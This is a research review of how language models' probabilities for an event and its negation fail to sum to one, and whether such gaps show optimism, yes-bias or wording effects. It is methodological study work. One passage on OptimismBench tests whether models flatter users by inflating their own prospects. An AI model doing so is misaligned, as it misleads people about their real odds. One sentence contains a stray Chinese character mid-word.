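With first-token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. Its written answers were usually consistent, with only 12% of pairs having a sum that differed from one by more than 0.1, compared with 19% for Jev. But 70% of Qwen's written answers were either 0.05 or 0.95, and a model that gives such extreme answers makes large errors when the two answers in a pair are inconsistent.

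Random variation explains little of this. Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its absolute gap, and the floor for Qwen's first-token readout was 0.006.

A second concern is that confidence can hide a gap, just as it can hide a pull toward yes or no. So Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 253 pairs where Jev gave the statement nearly the same probability as Qwen's first-token readout did. Jev's absolute gap fell to 0.028, while Qwen's remained large at 0.257. Confidence also matters within a single model, as Jev's gap was 0.142 on the statements it was least sure about and 0.018 on those it was most sure about. A tester who compares welcome with unwelcome outcomes should therefore match them for probability first.

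Two of the labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already express a denial, so adding "not" creates a double negative that is easy to misread. Removing these double negatives increased Qwen's first-token gap to 0.385, so they were not the main problem. The word "not" was not the main problem either. In this readout, Qwen underrated the complement both when the question used "not" (a signed gap of −0.264) and when it named the two other labels instead, as "either X or Y" (−0.327).

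Because exactly one of three labels applies, consistent answers must average one third for the single labels and two thirds for their negations. Li and colleagues can therefore tell how much of a gap comes from the labels and how much from the negations, which a single pair of answers cannot show. Jev and the written readout from Qwen had the same signed gap of +0.054. Most of Jev's gap came from the single labels, which it rated 0.047 too high, compared with 0.007 for the negations. Most of Qwen's came from the negations, which were 0.046 too high, compared with 0.009 for the labels.

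Support theory fits neither system well. Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14, which is above one, as the theory would predict for people, but Qwen's first-token probabilities summed to only 0.71. Both systems also gave the explicit "either X or Y" a lower probability than the vaguer "not", although the theory predicts the opposite.

The study lacks an ordinary paraphrase control, which is a weakness for the Jev result. Jev's answers to the two descriptions of the same complement differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its absolute gap of 0.064, so much of that gap could be general sensitivity to wording. For Qwen's first-token readout, the corresponding difference was 0.106, well below its absolute gap of 0.293.

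### Failures without the word "not"

Imel and Qi did include paraphrases, but they tested much smaller models, with three to four billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They constructed 24 artificial worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes. In one, a sealed box contains a single token that is either red or blue, so the complement of "the token is red" is "the token is blue". Half of the requests included an error-free record of which outcome had occurred.

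The absolute gap was two to ten times the paraphrase effect for all three models, with and without the record. Replacing "blue" with "not red" increased the gap for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma, so trouble with negation can't explain the gap in all three models. Even with the record, the answers from Qwen and Llama did not sum to exactly one in about a quarter of the pairs.

Unlike in a plain forecasting question, each model played a member of a group and saw its own earlier probability along with those of four peers. When the claim changed from red to blue, the experimenters converted these numbers too, so that 25% for red became 75% for blue. Some of the inconsistency may come from how the models handled the converted numbers.

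The gap also varied with the prompt, even for the same model. Qwen's average sum of 1.18 came from a related simulation in which it had no source text. When it had the text, the signed gap averaged −0.11. A reminder that complementary probabilities sum to one made Gemma more consistent, but it increased Qwen's gap by about 0.1 when Qwen had no evidence. A gap measured with one prompt therefore can't simply be subtracted from forecasts made with another.

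### From gaps to betting losses

The first results for forecasts are now of historical interest because they come from two OpenAI models of 2023. Fluri and colleagues gave the models 175 questions and their opposites, and found a mean absolute gap of 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4. The paraphrase effects were 0.21 and 0.13. Each paraphrase figure is based on the largest difference among several versions of a question, which tends to exceed the difference between any two of them, so GPT-4's results don't show that it had more trouble with paraphrases than with opposites. The gap and the paraphrase effect are comparable only if both come from the same number of answers.

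They also tried to reduce the gap by having the model work out the opposite question first and then answer both together. This reduced GPT-4's gap to 0.06, but its paraphrase effect rose from 0.13 to 0.17. A model can therefore improve on the complement check without becoming more consistent in general.

Paleka and colleagues object to measuring a gap as a plain difference. The answers 50% and 60% miss 100% by ten points, and so do 89% and 1%, but the second pair is arguably worse, because a probability of 1% is a much stronger statement than one of 11%. They imagine a trader who bets against the forecaster in a particular kind of market, and measure the profit that the trader can guarantee. For two answers p and q to opposite questions, it is

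−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. They count any pair that scores 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of opposites and 56% of paraphrases in a set of questions from forecasting websites, and on 52% and 53% in a set from news articles. The similar rates suggest that o1-mini had trouble with rewording of any kind.

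Passing the check is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that answers 50% to everything always passes. Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, those with larger gaps tended to forecast worse on the website questions (a correlation of 0.60) but somewhat better on the news questions (−0.36).

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) extends the betting idea to whole sets of related events. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes money whatever happens. Suppose a model's price is 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the student passes and 55 cents for one that pays a dollar if she does not. A trader can sell both for $1.15 and must pay out exactly one dollar. The measure is the guaranteed profit divided by the total face value of the tickets traded, here 15 cents on two dollars, or 0.075. For a single pair of opposites, it equals half the absolute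 gap between the sum of the two prices and one dollar.

### Whether newer models still fail

The most striking reported success is that of GPT-5 in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). The study had GPT-5 answer as 553 simulated Americans, matched to real participants in an earlier experiment, and estimate the chances that Trump or Biden would win various states in 2020. The mean absolute difference between one and the sum of the two candidates' probabilities was 0.248 for the people and 0.00004 for GPT-5. GPT-5's figure is equivalent to about seven errors of one percentage point in 1,659 pairs. Li and colleagues take this near-perfect complementarity as a sign that larger models may be more consistent than the ones they tested.

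But each prompt to GPT-5 included its seven most recent questions and answers, and the six questions about single states (two candidates in three states) came first. When GPT-5 was asked about the second candidate in a state, the prompt already contained its number for the first, so it could subtract that number from 100. A control with unnamed candidates in the 2028 election gave similar results for complementarity, which rules out knowledge of the 2020 outcome as the explanation but not subtraction. GPT-5 was also less consistent where subtraction would not help. In 19% of its judgments about two events together, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, it rated the combination as more likely than one of the events alone.

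Andrews and Sarkar provide a better test of recent models because they put every question in a separate session. They showed fifteen models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The fourteen questions about each stock on a given day formed seven pairs of opposites. The most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002. Since the profit on a full set of questions is at least as large as the profit on any pair within it, this model's complement gap can't have averaged more than about 0.4 percentage points. So a model can give almost perfectly complementary probabilities in separate sessions, at least on questions it can largely answer by counting past returns.

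The other fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, all had higher figures, up to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. None was fully consistent, but their errors may involve overlapping ranges rather than an event and its complement, so the profits give only an upper limit on their complement gaps.

Further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B support the doubt about GPT-5. The model became more consistent when a question and its opposite appeared in the same request, and its inconsistency almost vanished when all fourteen appeared together. Randomness caused little of the inconsistency, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repeats.

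The experiment most relevant to testing for desirability bias added a short personal note to the question. Inconsistency rose when the person asking claimed to feel "really optimistic" about the stock, and also when they said they had a tenth of their savings in the company. A researcher might use notes like these to make one outcome more desirable. But inconsistency also rose when the note said only that the person had had coffee that morning, so the increase is not evidence of a preference. A tester should measure the signed gap again for every version of the prompt, including one with an irrelevant note.

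## What a pair of opposite questions can and cannot show

Suppose a tester writes two questions that are true opposites, asks them in separate conversations and finds a gap well above the noise. Algebra shows that she can't determine from the two answers whether the model's forecasts are optimistic.

### What cancels and what remains

Let p be the probability the model would give the good outcome without any distortion. Let a be the yes-pull, the amount the model adds to the probability of whichever outcome the question names. Let d be the desirability shift, the amount a preference adds to the probability of the good outcome.

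The simplest assumption about a preference is that it works symmetrically. If it makes the student seem 15 points more likely to pass, it also makes her seem 15 points less likely not to pass. The two answers are then:

good outcome: p + a + d

bad outcome: 1 − p + a − d

Adding them and subtracting one gives the complement gap:

gap = (p + a + d) + (1 − p + a − d) − 1 = 2a

Both p and d cancel, so the gap is twice the yes-pull whether the model has no preference or a strong one.

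To keep d, the tester can average the first answer with one minus the second:

midpoint = ½ [(p + a + d) + 1 − (1 − p + a − d)] = p + d

The yes-bias cancels in the midpoint, but the desirability bias d is still added to the undistorted forecast p. A midpoint of 75% could be an undistorted forecast of 75%, or a forecast of 60% plus 15 points of desirability bias. A single pair gives two answers but has three unknowns, so it can't separate p from d. The tester needs to know p from another source, or to change d while p stays the same, which takes an experiment with more than two questions.

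Imel and Qi repair inconsistent answers by replacing them with the midpoint and its complement. They show that this lowers the pair's average squared error by a quarter of the squared gap, whatever the outcome. The improvement comes entirely from removing the inconsistency.

### Three forecasters

Here are three invented forecasters who have the same evidence about the student, which supports a 60% chance of passing:

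| Forecaster | Passes | Does not pass | Gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent optimist | 75% | 25% | 0 | 75% |
| Yes-leaner | 68% | 48% | +16 | 60% |
| One-sided optimist | 75% | 40% | +15 | 67.5% |

The consistent optimist has the strongest preference, but his gap is zero because he raises the probability of passing by 15 points and lowers the probability of not passing by 15. The yes-leaner has no preference but adds 8 points to both probabilities, which gives a gap of 16. The one-sided optimist adds 15 points to the probability of passing but answers the question about not passing correctly, which gives a gap of 15. A tester who takes a positive gap as a sign of optimism would therefore miss the consistent optimist and mistake the yes-leaner for an optimist. She also couldn't tell the yes-leaner from the one-sided optimist by their gaps.

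More precise measurement wouldn't help her. A forecaster with no preference who thinks the evidence supports 67.5%, and who adds 7.5 points to the probability of whatever he is asked about, would answer 75% to the original question and 40% to its opposite, the same as the one-sided optimist.

GPT-5's forecasts of the 2020 election are an example of a gap close to zero. Imannezhad and colleagues report that GPT-5 put Trump 35.6 points ahead in Ohio on average, which implies roughly 68% for Trump and 32% for Biden. If an undistorted forecast had been 73% and 27%, and a preference for Biden had shifted it by five points, the sum would still have been 100. Sums close to 100 are therefore not evidence that GPT-5 was politically neutral, and wouldn't be even if it had been unable to see its earlier answers.

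Making forecasts consistent also does surprisingly little to improve their accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast real events with the help of news searches, and also asked it about opposites and other logically related events. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, by only 2.8%. A small model trained to reconcile the forecasts by reading GPT-5.1's reasoning improved the score by 9.3%, although it left some contradictions in place. Checking the forecasts for contradictions evidently didn't reveal most of their error.

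If the answers to two opposite questions add up to 16 points more or less than 100%, at least one of them must be wrong by 8 points or more, whatever the right probability is.

### When a preference affects one side more

A preference need not be symmetric. In separate conversations, a wish for the student to pass might influence the model when the question names passing and do nothing when it names the opposite. Let g be the amount by which the preference raises the good outcome, and h the amount by which it lowers the bad one. The gap becomes:

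gap = 2a + g − h

So a positive gap would be a sign of optimism if the model had no yes-pull and its preference shifted its forecast of the good outcome more than its forecast of the bad one. We have to assume this to read the gap as optimism. The assumption isn't absurd, but it is about how the preference works, which we can't check from the two answers.

The opposite asymmetry, in which wishful thinking consists mainly of playing down bad outcomes, is just as conceivable. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann et al. ask whether wishful thinking is more common in people who face a possible loss. They note that field studies, which suggest wishful thinking, usually concern bad outcomes, while laboratory studies, which have mixed results, concern good ones. A model that played down bad outcomes might answer 60% for passing and only 25% for not passing. Its gap would be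 −15, and a tester who reads negative gaps as pessimism would call the model pessimistic even though it underrated the chance of failing.

Stakes may also make both outcomes seem more likely. In four studies reported in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) found that people rated both desirable and undesirable events as more likely than similar neutral ones. He suggests that people mistake the arousal of having something at stake for a sign that the event is likely. This effect makes h negative in the formula. With g = 8 and h = −8, the answers are 68% and 48%, the same as the yes-leaner's.

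This undermines an otherwise sensible correction, which is to measure the gap on dull questions, such as whether a committee meeting will last more than an hour, and subtract it from the gap on questions that matter. If the dull questions had no gap and the exam question had one of 16 points, the difference could reflect a preference, but an effect like Vosgerau's could也produce it without favouring either outcome. Nobody has shown that language models have such an effect, so the possibility is a reason for caution about the correction and doesn't explain any model's results.

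### OptimismBench

OptimismBench is the largest attempt to find optimism with opposite questions. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 scenarios without stated odds, ten each on everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one, a clothing store considers selling online, and in another, someone has kept up a home exercise routine for two weeks. They meant the scenarios to allow reasonable estimates between 20% and 80%.

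Sixteen models from eight companies gave a number from 0 to 100 for the good outcome and, in a separate request, for the bad one. Each question was repeated five to ten times. The instructions told the models to estimate the probability regardless of whether the outcome would be good or bad. For each scenario, the score is:

Skew = good − (100 − bad)

Without the brackets, this is good + bad − 100, the complement gap in percentage points. A model's overall Skew is the average across scenarios, leaving out answers of exactly 50.

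By this measure, fourteen of the sixteen models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. All sixteen scores differed from zero by more than chance would explain.

The formula adds the probability of the bad outcome, which is why GPT-5.4 counted as pessimistic when it gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. If it had put the chance of not passing at 40%, a much gloomier forecast, the Skew would have been +12 and the model would have counted as optimistic. The same problem affects the paper's opening example, in which a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The missing 15 points do expose a distortion, as the paper says, but the Skew is −15, so a model that gives failure a very low probability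 scores as a pessimist.

For six models, Cho and Koshiyama also report the average answers to the good and bad questions separately, from a smaller run with five answers per question. The last column below is the midpoint calculated from their figures:

| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Skew | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
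| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

GPT-5.4, Haiku and Gemini Pro all score as optimistic, yet they rate the bad outcomes as more likely than the good ones. Haiku and Gemini Pro even have slightly lower midpoints than Sonnet, which scores as pessimistic. The Skews span about 21 points and the midpoints only five, so the six models differ mostly in how much probability they assign in total. Because every model saw the same scenarios, the midpoints show which models give good outcomes better odds, but a higher midpoint could come from a preference or from a different reading of the evidence.

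### What post-training changed

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven models before and after post-training, the stage of training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. The Skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen models. It rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models and by 53.5 points in a small Gemma model. It fell by 2.8 points in a Mistral model, but that result means little because only 11% of the model's answers before post-training were readable. In two of the Llama models, around 60% were readable.

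These changes are large and agree within the Qwen and Llama families, which suggests that post-training affects how models answer opposite questions. They aren't enough to support the paper's conclusion that post-training "sets the sign" of a model's optimism. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, so its average probabilities summed to 116% before post-training and almost exactly 100% afterwards. The model may have lost some optimism or some of a pull toward yes, or it may have become more consistent while keeping whatever preference it had. Llama-3.2-1B went from −33.7 to +7.3, which counts as a swing from pessimism to optimism, but its sums also came much closer to consistency on average, going from 66% to 107%.

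The proposed explanation for the Llama result is that Meta's post-training rewarded helpfulness, which earlier work had linked to overconfidence. That could be right, but a model trained to be agreeable might also become more likely to accept any proposition, which would raise its Skew in the same way.

### How far the paper's checks go

Cho and Koshiyama anticipated several objections, and their checks do rule some things out.

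They compare the average answer on each side with 50, and so call GPT-5.4-mini's answers joint inflation rather than directional optimism. This reading is fair, and with it they concede that a high Skew can occur without optimism, although GPT-5.4-mini still counts among the fourteen optimistic models. But to say which side is distorted, one has to assume that the right probability for the good outcomes averaged 50%, which the scenarios don't guarantee. If it averaged 60%, a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 60% on the good outcomes and 40% on the bad ones, and would look like an optimist.

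The paper's conclusion that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and judges risks about right also depends on the choice of 50. Sonnet's averages were 43.4% for good outcomes and 48.9% for bad ones. If the correct averages were 45% and 55%, Sonnet underestimated good outcomes by only 1.6 points and bad ones by 6.1, so it judged opportunities about right and underestimated risks. Li and colleagues could properly compare averages with the correct values because their three-label design fixed those values in advance. They interpret a positive gap as a lean toward "yes".

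A second set of fifteen scenarios stated the odds or made them easy to calculate, such as a graduate program that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model reported the correct value, and the Skew was zero. This makes it unlikely that the models misunderstood the scale, couldn't handle the opposite question or added a fixed number of points to every answer. But it can't distinguish yes-bias from desirability bias, because both can disappear when the answer is given or easy to calculate. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion arises when a model has to construct a probability, which is reasonable whichever bias is responsible.

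To rule out flattery, they changed who the scenario was about, from a stranger to "you" or a close friend. The effect was less than 2 points. This check might have caught a model that gave high numbers only for the user's own prospects. But if the 2 points refer to the Skew, the check could miss symmetric flattery. A model that raised the user's chance of passing by 10 points and lowered the chance of not passing by 10 would have the same Skew as before. Changing the person also doesn't reverse which outcome is desirable, since passing an exam is good news for both a stranger and a friend.

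Two further experiments by Cho and Koshiyama provide weaker evidence of desirability bias than they appear to. When a sentence of good or bad news was added to the scenario, GPT-5.4's estimates differed by 20.5 points between the two versions and Sonnet's by 25.8, while each model's Skew kept its sign. A yes-pull should produce the same pattern, because the news changes p, and p cancels out of the Skew. Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they treat as removing about a third of the Skew of +10. But a model that followed the warning by lowering its estimates for good outcomes and raising those for bad ones by the same amount would not have changed its Skew.

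The Skew also kept its sign when the prompt or sampling randomness changed, and it varied much less between languages than between models. So it is a stable property of a model, and someone choosing a forecaster would want to know about it, even if it is unclear what to call it.

The paper may be most accurate where it says that Skew measures "internal consistency". Cho and Koshiyama add that its size should be interpreted relative to other models and not as a departure from the truth. Taken literally, this is correct, and it makes most of the objections above unnecessary. But it doesn't justify the word "optimistic", even for comparisons between models, because models also differ in how strongly they tend to answer yes. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* reports that researchers have used agreement with opposite statements to measure acquiescence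 in surveys of people. Survey researchers would probably recognise Skew as a measure of acquiescence.

The results do not rule out a preference for good outcomes in the fourteen models. Some of them may well have one, and if it mainly affects the good side, it may contribute to the Skew. All sixteen models, including the two that scored as pessimistic, could also have a symmetric preference of any size.

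### The word "not"

The algebra assumes that the model's pull toward yes is equally strong on both questions. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on personality questionnaires, calls the equivalent assumption about people improbable. People's tendency to agree would have to be equally strong for statements keyed in both directions, and work in much the same way whether or not a statement contains a negation.

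In OptimismBench, the bad outcome tends to be worded with a "not", so errors in handling negation can look like desirability bias. Suppose a model has no desirability bias, correctly puts the student's chance of passing at 60%, and overestimates the probability of any statement containing "not" by 6 points. It answers 60% for passing and 46% for not passing. Its Skew is +6, which classifies it as optimistic, even though its only error was to overestimate the chance of failure.

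Haiku and Gemini Pro could be examples of this. Their answers averaged close to 50% for good outcomes and about 56% for bad ones. Cho and Koshiyama describe the pattern as "moderate optimism through one-sided distortion", but overrating negated sentences, as Qwen did in its written answers, would also produce it.

Unequal pulls distort the midpoint too. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that a bill passes, and a model with no preference adds 10 points to "passes" but only 4 to "does not pass". It answers 70% and 44%. The second answer implies a 56% chance of passing, so the midpoint is 63%, and the extra three points look like a desirability shift. Asking more questions of the same form would measure those three points more precisely but wouldn't show what caused them. The tester also needs questions in which the welcome outcome is worded with "not", such as whether a patient's illness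 will not return.

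## Separating the tone of the words from the outcome

A model that assigns too high a probability to "the student passes" and too low a probability to "the student fails" may be responding to how desirable the outcomes are or only to the tone of the words.

Valence framing means describing the same fact in positive or negative words. In the standard example, from Levin and Gaeth's *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, consumers rated ground beef more favorably when it was labeled "75% lean" than when it was labeled "25% fat". The difference was smaller when the consumers tasted the beef, presumably because tasting gave them more information than the label did.

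In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) call this attribute framing because the label describes a single property. They distinguish it from risky-choice framing, which presents the results of a gamble as gains or losses, and from goal framing, which stresses the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting. They argue that a positive label works by bringing positive associations to mind.

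Both the scenario and the question in a forecasting test can carry tone. For example, the scenario might say that a student attended 80% of her classes or that she missed 20% of them. If the tester copies the scenario word for word into every version, only the wording of the question can vary in tone.

### When the choice of words is a clue

A model that responds to the wording isn't necessarily making a mistake. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two logically equivalent descriptions are interchangeable only if they are also equivalent in information, meaning that a listener can't infer anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain how this could apply to the beef. A speaker who says "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than that, and one who says "25% fat" suggests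 that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who makes these inferences will reasonably prefer the first label.

The same can happen with a forecast. Suppose half of the students people ask about are strong, with an 80% chance of passing, and half are weak, with a 40% chance. People ask "Will she fail?" about three quarters of the weak students and one quarter of the strong ones, and "Will she pass?" about the rest. A listener who knows these habits but nothing about the particular student should answer 70% when asked whether she will pass and 50% when asked whether she will fail. The two answers sum to 120%, even though the listener has no preference for either outcome and has made no error.

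Language models learn from text whose writers chose their words for reasons, so they may well have picked up habits like these. But in a test the wording is a false clue, because the tester writes both questions about the same student. The shift is an artifact of the test, whether or not it is also a fault in the model. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) similarly argues that different answers to paraphrases aren't evidence of failure if people might legitimately read the two versions differently.

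One could tell the model that a coin toss decided which wording it would see. Any shift in the forecast that came from inferring something from the speaker's choice of wording should then disappear. If the shift remains, the model may be reacting to the word itself, or it may have ignored the note about the coin toss.

### Four wordings of one exam

The four sentences use each verb with and without a negation: "passes", "does not pass", "fails" and "does not fail". Let p be the undistorted chance of passing, a the yes-pull and d the desirability shift, all in percentage points. Let n be the points that a negation adds to an answer, which is below zero if "not" lowers it. Let v be the points that a positive verb adds, and assume that a negative verb subtracts the same amount.

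Here is an invented model with p = 60, a = 5, n = −4, v = 3 and d = 2:

| Sentence | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The student passes | p + a + v + d | 60 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 70 |
| The student does not pass | 100 − p + a + n + v − d | 40 + 5 − 4 + 3 − 2 = 42 |
| The student fails | 100 − p + a − v − d | 40 + 5 − 3 − 2 = 40 |
| The student does not fail | p + a + n − v + d | 60 + 5 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 60 |

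The tester sees only the answers 70, 42, 40 and 60. To find the effect of the verb, she adds up the two "pass" answers and subtracts the two "fail" answers. Everything except the verb cancels:

4v = (70 + 42) − (40 + 60) = 12, so v = 3

For the negation, she subtracts the two affirmative answers from the two negated ones:

2n = (42 + 60) − (70 + 40) = −8, so n = −4

The two affirmative answers sum to 110, ten more than they should, so the yes-pull is 5. Finally, she subtracts the answers about the unwelcome outcome from the answers about the welcome one:

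4(p + d) − 200 = (70 + 60) − (42 + 40) = 48, so p + d = 62

Two questions wouldn't have been enough. With "passes" and "does not pass", the complement gap is +12. The yes-pull contributes 10 points, the verb 6, the negation −4 and the preference 0. The midpoint of that pair is 64, which is 2 points too high because the negation lowered only one of the answers. With "passes" and "fails", the midpoint is 65, which is 3 points too high because of the verbs.

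Even so, the tester has recovered 62 instead of 60. The four wordings can't separate p from d any more than a single pair can, because p and d have the same sign in every row of the table.

The calculation also can't show that an assumption is wrong, because it finds four quantities (a, n, v and p + d) from four answers and so fits any answers perfectly. The most doubtful assumption is that tone belongs to the verb, so that "does not fail" sounds as negative as "fails". A model might respond to the tone of the whole phrase instead. "Does not fail" would then be mildly positive and "does not pass" mildly negative, and the tone would raise the answers about the welcome outcome and lower the others, exactly as a preference does. The four wordings can therefore separate a preference from the tone of the verb but not from the tone of the whole phrase. For example, a model with p = 60, no preference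 and a 2-point response to the tone of the phrase would also answer 70, 42, 40 and 60 if a, n and v were unchanged.

The value of v may also differ between topics, so one measured on exams may be wrong for epidemics. *DeFrame* (2026), which tests social bias in models under positive and negative wording, reports that the wording with more influence varies with the task and the demographic group.

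### "Fails" is not quite "does not pass"

Suppose the student has a 60% chance of passing and a 3% chance of falling ill and neither passing nor failing. A model with no distortions should answer 60% for "passes", 40% for "does not pass", 37% for "fails" and 63% for "does not fail". From these answers, the formulas would give a false negation effect of +3 points and a false yes-pull of −1.5, and would put p + d at 61.5. The estimate of v would still be correctly zero, because "passes" and "does not pass" are true complements, as are "fails" and "does not fail".

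The tester can state in every version that missing the exam counts as failing, so that passing and failing cover every case. She should then check that the model follows this definition, for example by asking whether a student who missed the exam has failed.

Many events don't have a usable opposite. A startup may go years without either succeeding or failing, and a patient who doesn't recover may live with the illness. No everyday verb describes an earthquake not striking. "Survives" and "dies" work well if the question gives a date, and "wins" and "loses" work if the rules exclude a draw.

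When no suitable verb exists, the tester can still estimate n from events described in neutral words. Imel and Qi used pairs such as on and off, or before and after, in which neither word is better news than the other. When the models had no evidence, replacing the second word with a negation of the first changed the absolute complement gap by less than 0.15 in most of the artificial worlds. When the models could see the evidence, the change for Qwen was large in a few worlds and went in both directions. A negation effect measured on one event may therefore be a poor estimate for another, so the tester should average over many events.

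Models may also reword the question before answering. When Cho and Koshiyama asked GPT-5.4 for the chance that the student "does not pass", it answered 20% and explained that "failure is less likely". If a model first changes "does not pass" to "fails", it will show a smaller difference between the two wordings than a model that answers directly.

### Gains, losses and advice

Three of the 2026 studies of positive and negative wording in language models cover gains and losses. All found large effects, but on advice and choices rather than forecasts.

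Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios in which someone considers a serious step, such as a medical treatment, an investment or a legal claim. The chance of success in each was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Each scenario had a gain, a loss and a neutral version. For example, the gain version might give an "80% chance of success" and the loss version a "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received each version in a separate request and recommended the step, advised against it or answered "uncertain".

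The models gave usable answers to all three versions in 6,644 cases. In 32.41% of these, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions, although only 0.63% were switches between yes and no. Nearly all the other changes were from "uncertain" to "no" (1,301 cases) or from "yes" to "uncertain" (681 cases) as the wording went from gain to loss. At least 92% of the changes therefore made the advice less favorable under the loss wording. Random variation explains only a small part of this, because in a follow-up with three of the models, answers disagreed 34% of the time between opposite wordings, compared with 7% when the same wording was repeated.

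This design can't show what the models were responding to, because the loss wording changes three things at once. "Not succeeding" negates a positive verb, as "does not pass" does, it names the unwelcome outcome, and it comes with a different number. The loss wording raised the models' risk ratings most when the chance of success was 20%, so that the loss version printed "80%". The increase was 0.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with only 0.11 when the chance of success was 80%.

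*Double Attribute Frames* notes that research on attribute framing in people had lacked a condition that presents both descriptions together. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the chance of success and the chance of failure side by side, disagreement between the gain and loss versions fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. People still seem to be affected by framing when they answer both versions separately. In *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, Lambdin and Shaffer (2009) gave 89 students two versions of a choice between a safe program and a gamble, with 600 lives at stake. In the version about people saved, 62% chose the safe program, compared with 34% in the version about deaths.

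Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used the same kind of gamble to test whether more information weakens the effect. Their four scenarios put 600 people, units of equipment, hectares of forest or thousands of dollars at risk. The safe option kept a third for certain, and the risky option kept either everything or nothing. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with details such as cost and timing, or it had to choose without any. The models made 11,519 choices in all. The table shows how many percentage points more often they chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording:

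| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Two cards reduced the difference in every model, much as tasting the beef did for consumers. With more cards, the difference kept shrinking in some models but grew again in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini. The reduction is hard to interpret because most of the cards contained reasons against the gamble. A model that gambled under loss wording may have switched to the safe option because of those reasons, without becoming less sensitive to the wording. The prompt format also differed between the prompts with no cards and those with two.

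One scenario repeats the problem with "fails". In the gain version, 200 people would be saved, and in the loss version, 400 would die, but the gain version didn't specify what would happen to the other 400. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the difference remaining with cards came from this scenario. Without it, the difference was at most 3 points. The six models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and all answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were largely unaffected by gain and loss wording.

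The third study, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. It gave Jev a classic choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, along with an edited version of the same problem. Jev chose the certain outcome in all but 15 of 2,000 responses, so wording seemed to have almost no effect on its choices, but it did affect its probabilities. The loss wording raised the probability Jev gave the gamble by an average of 34.31 points in the classic version and lowered it by 10.67 in the edited version. A tester who recorded only the choices would have missed both shifts. Because the shifts went in opposite directions, negative words are unlikely to have one fixed effect on Jev.

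Jev's numbers are the probabilities it assigned to the two answer options, not forecasts of how likely the gamble was to succeed. In the other two studies, the prompt stated the odds, or at least a range, so the models had little or nothing to forecast. A model could use the stated 80% under both wordings and still give different advice, because advice also depends on how bad a failure would be and how much risk is acceptable.

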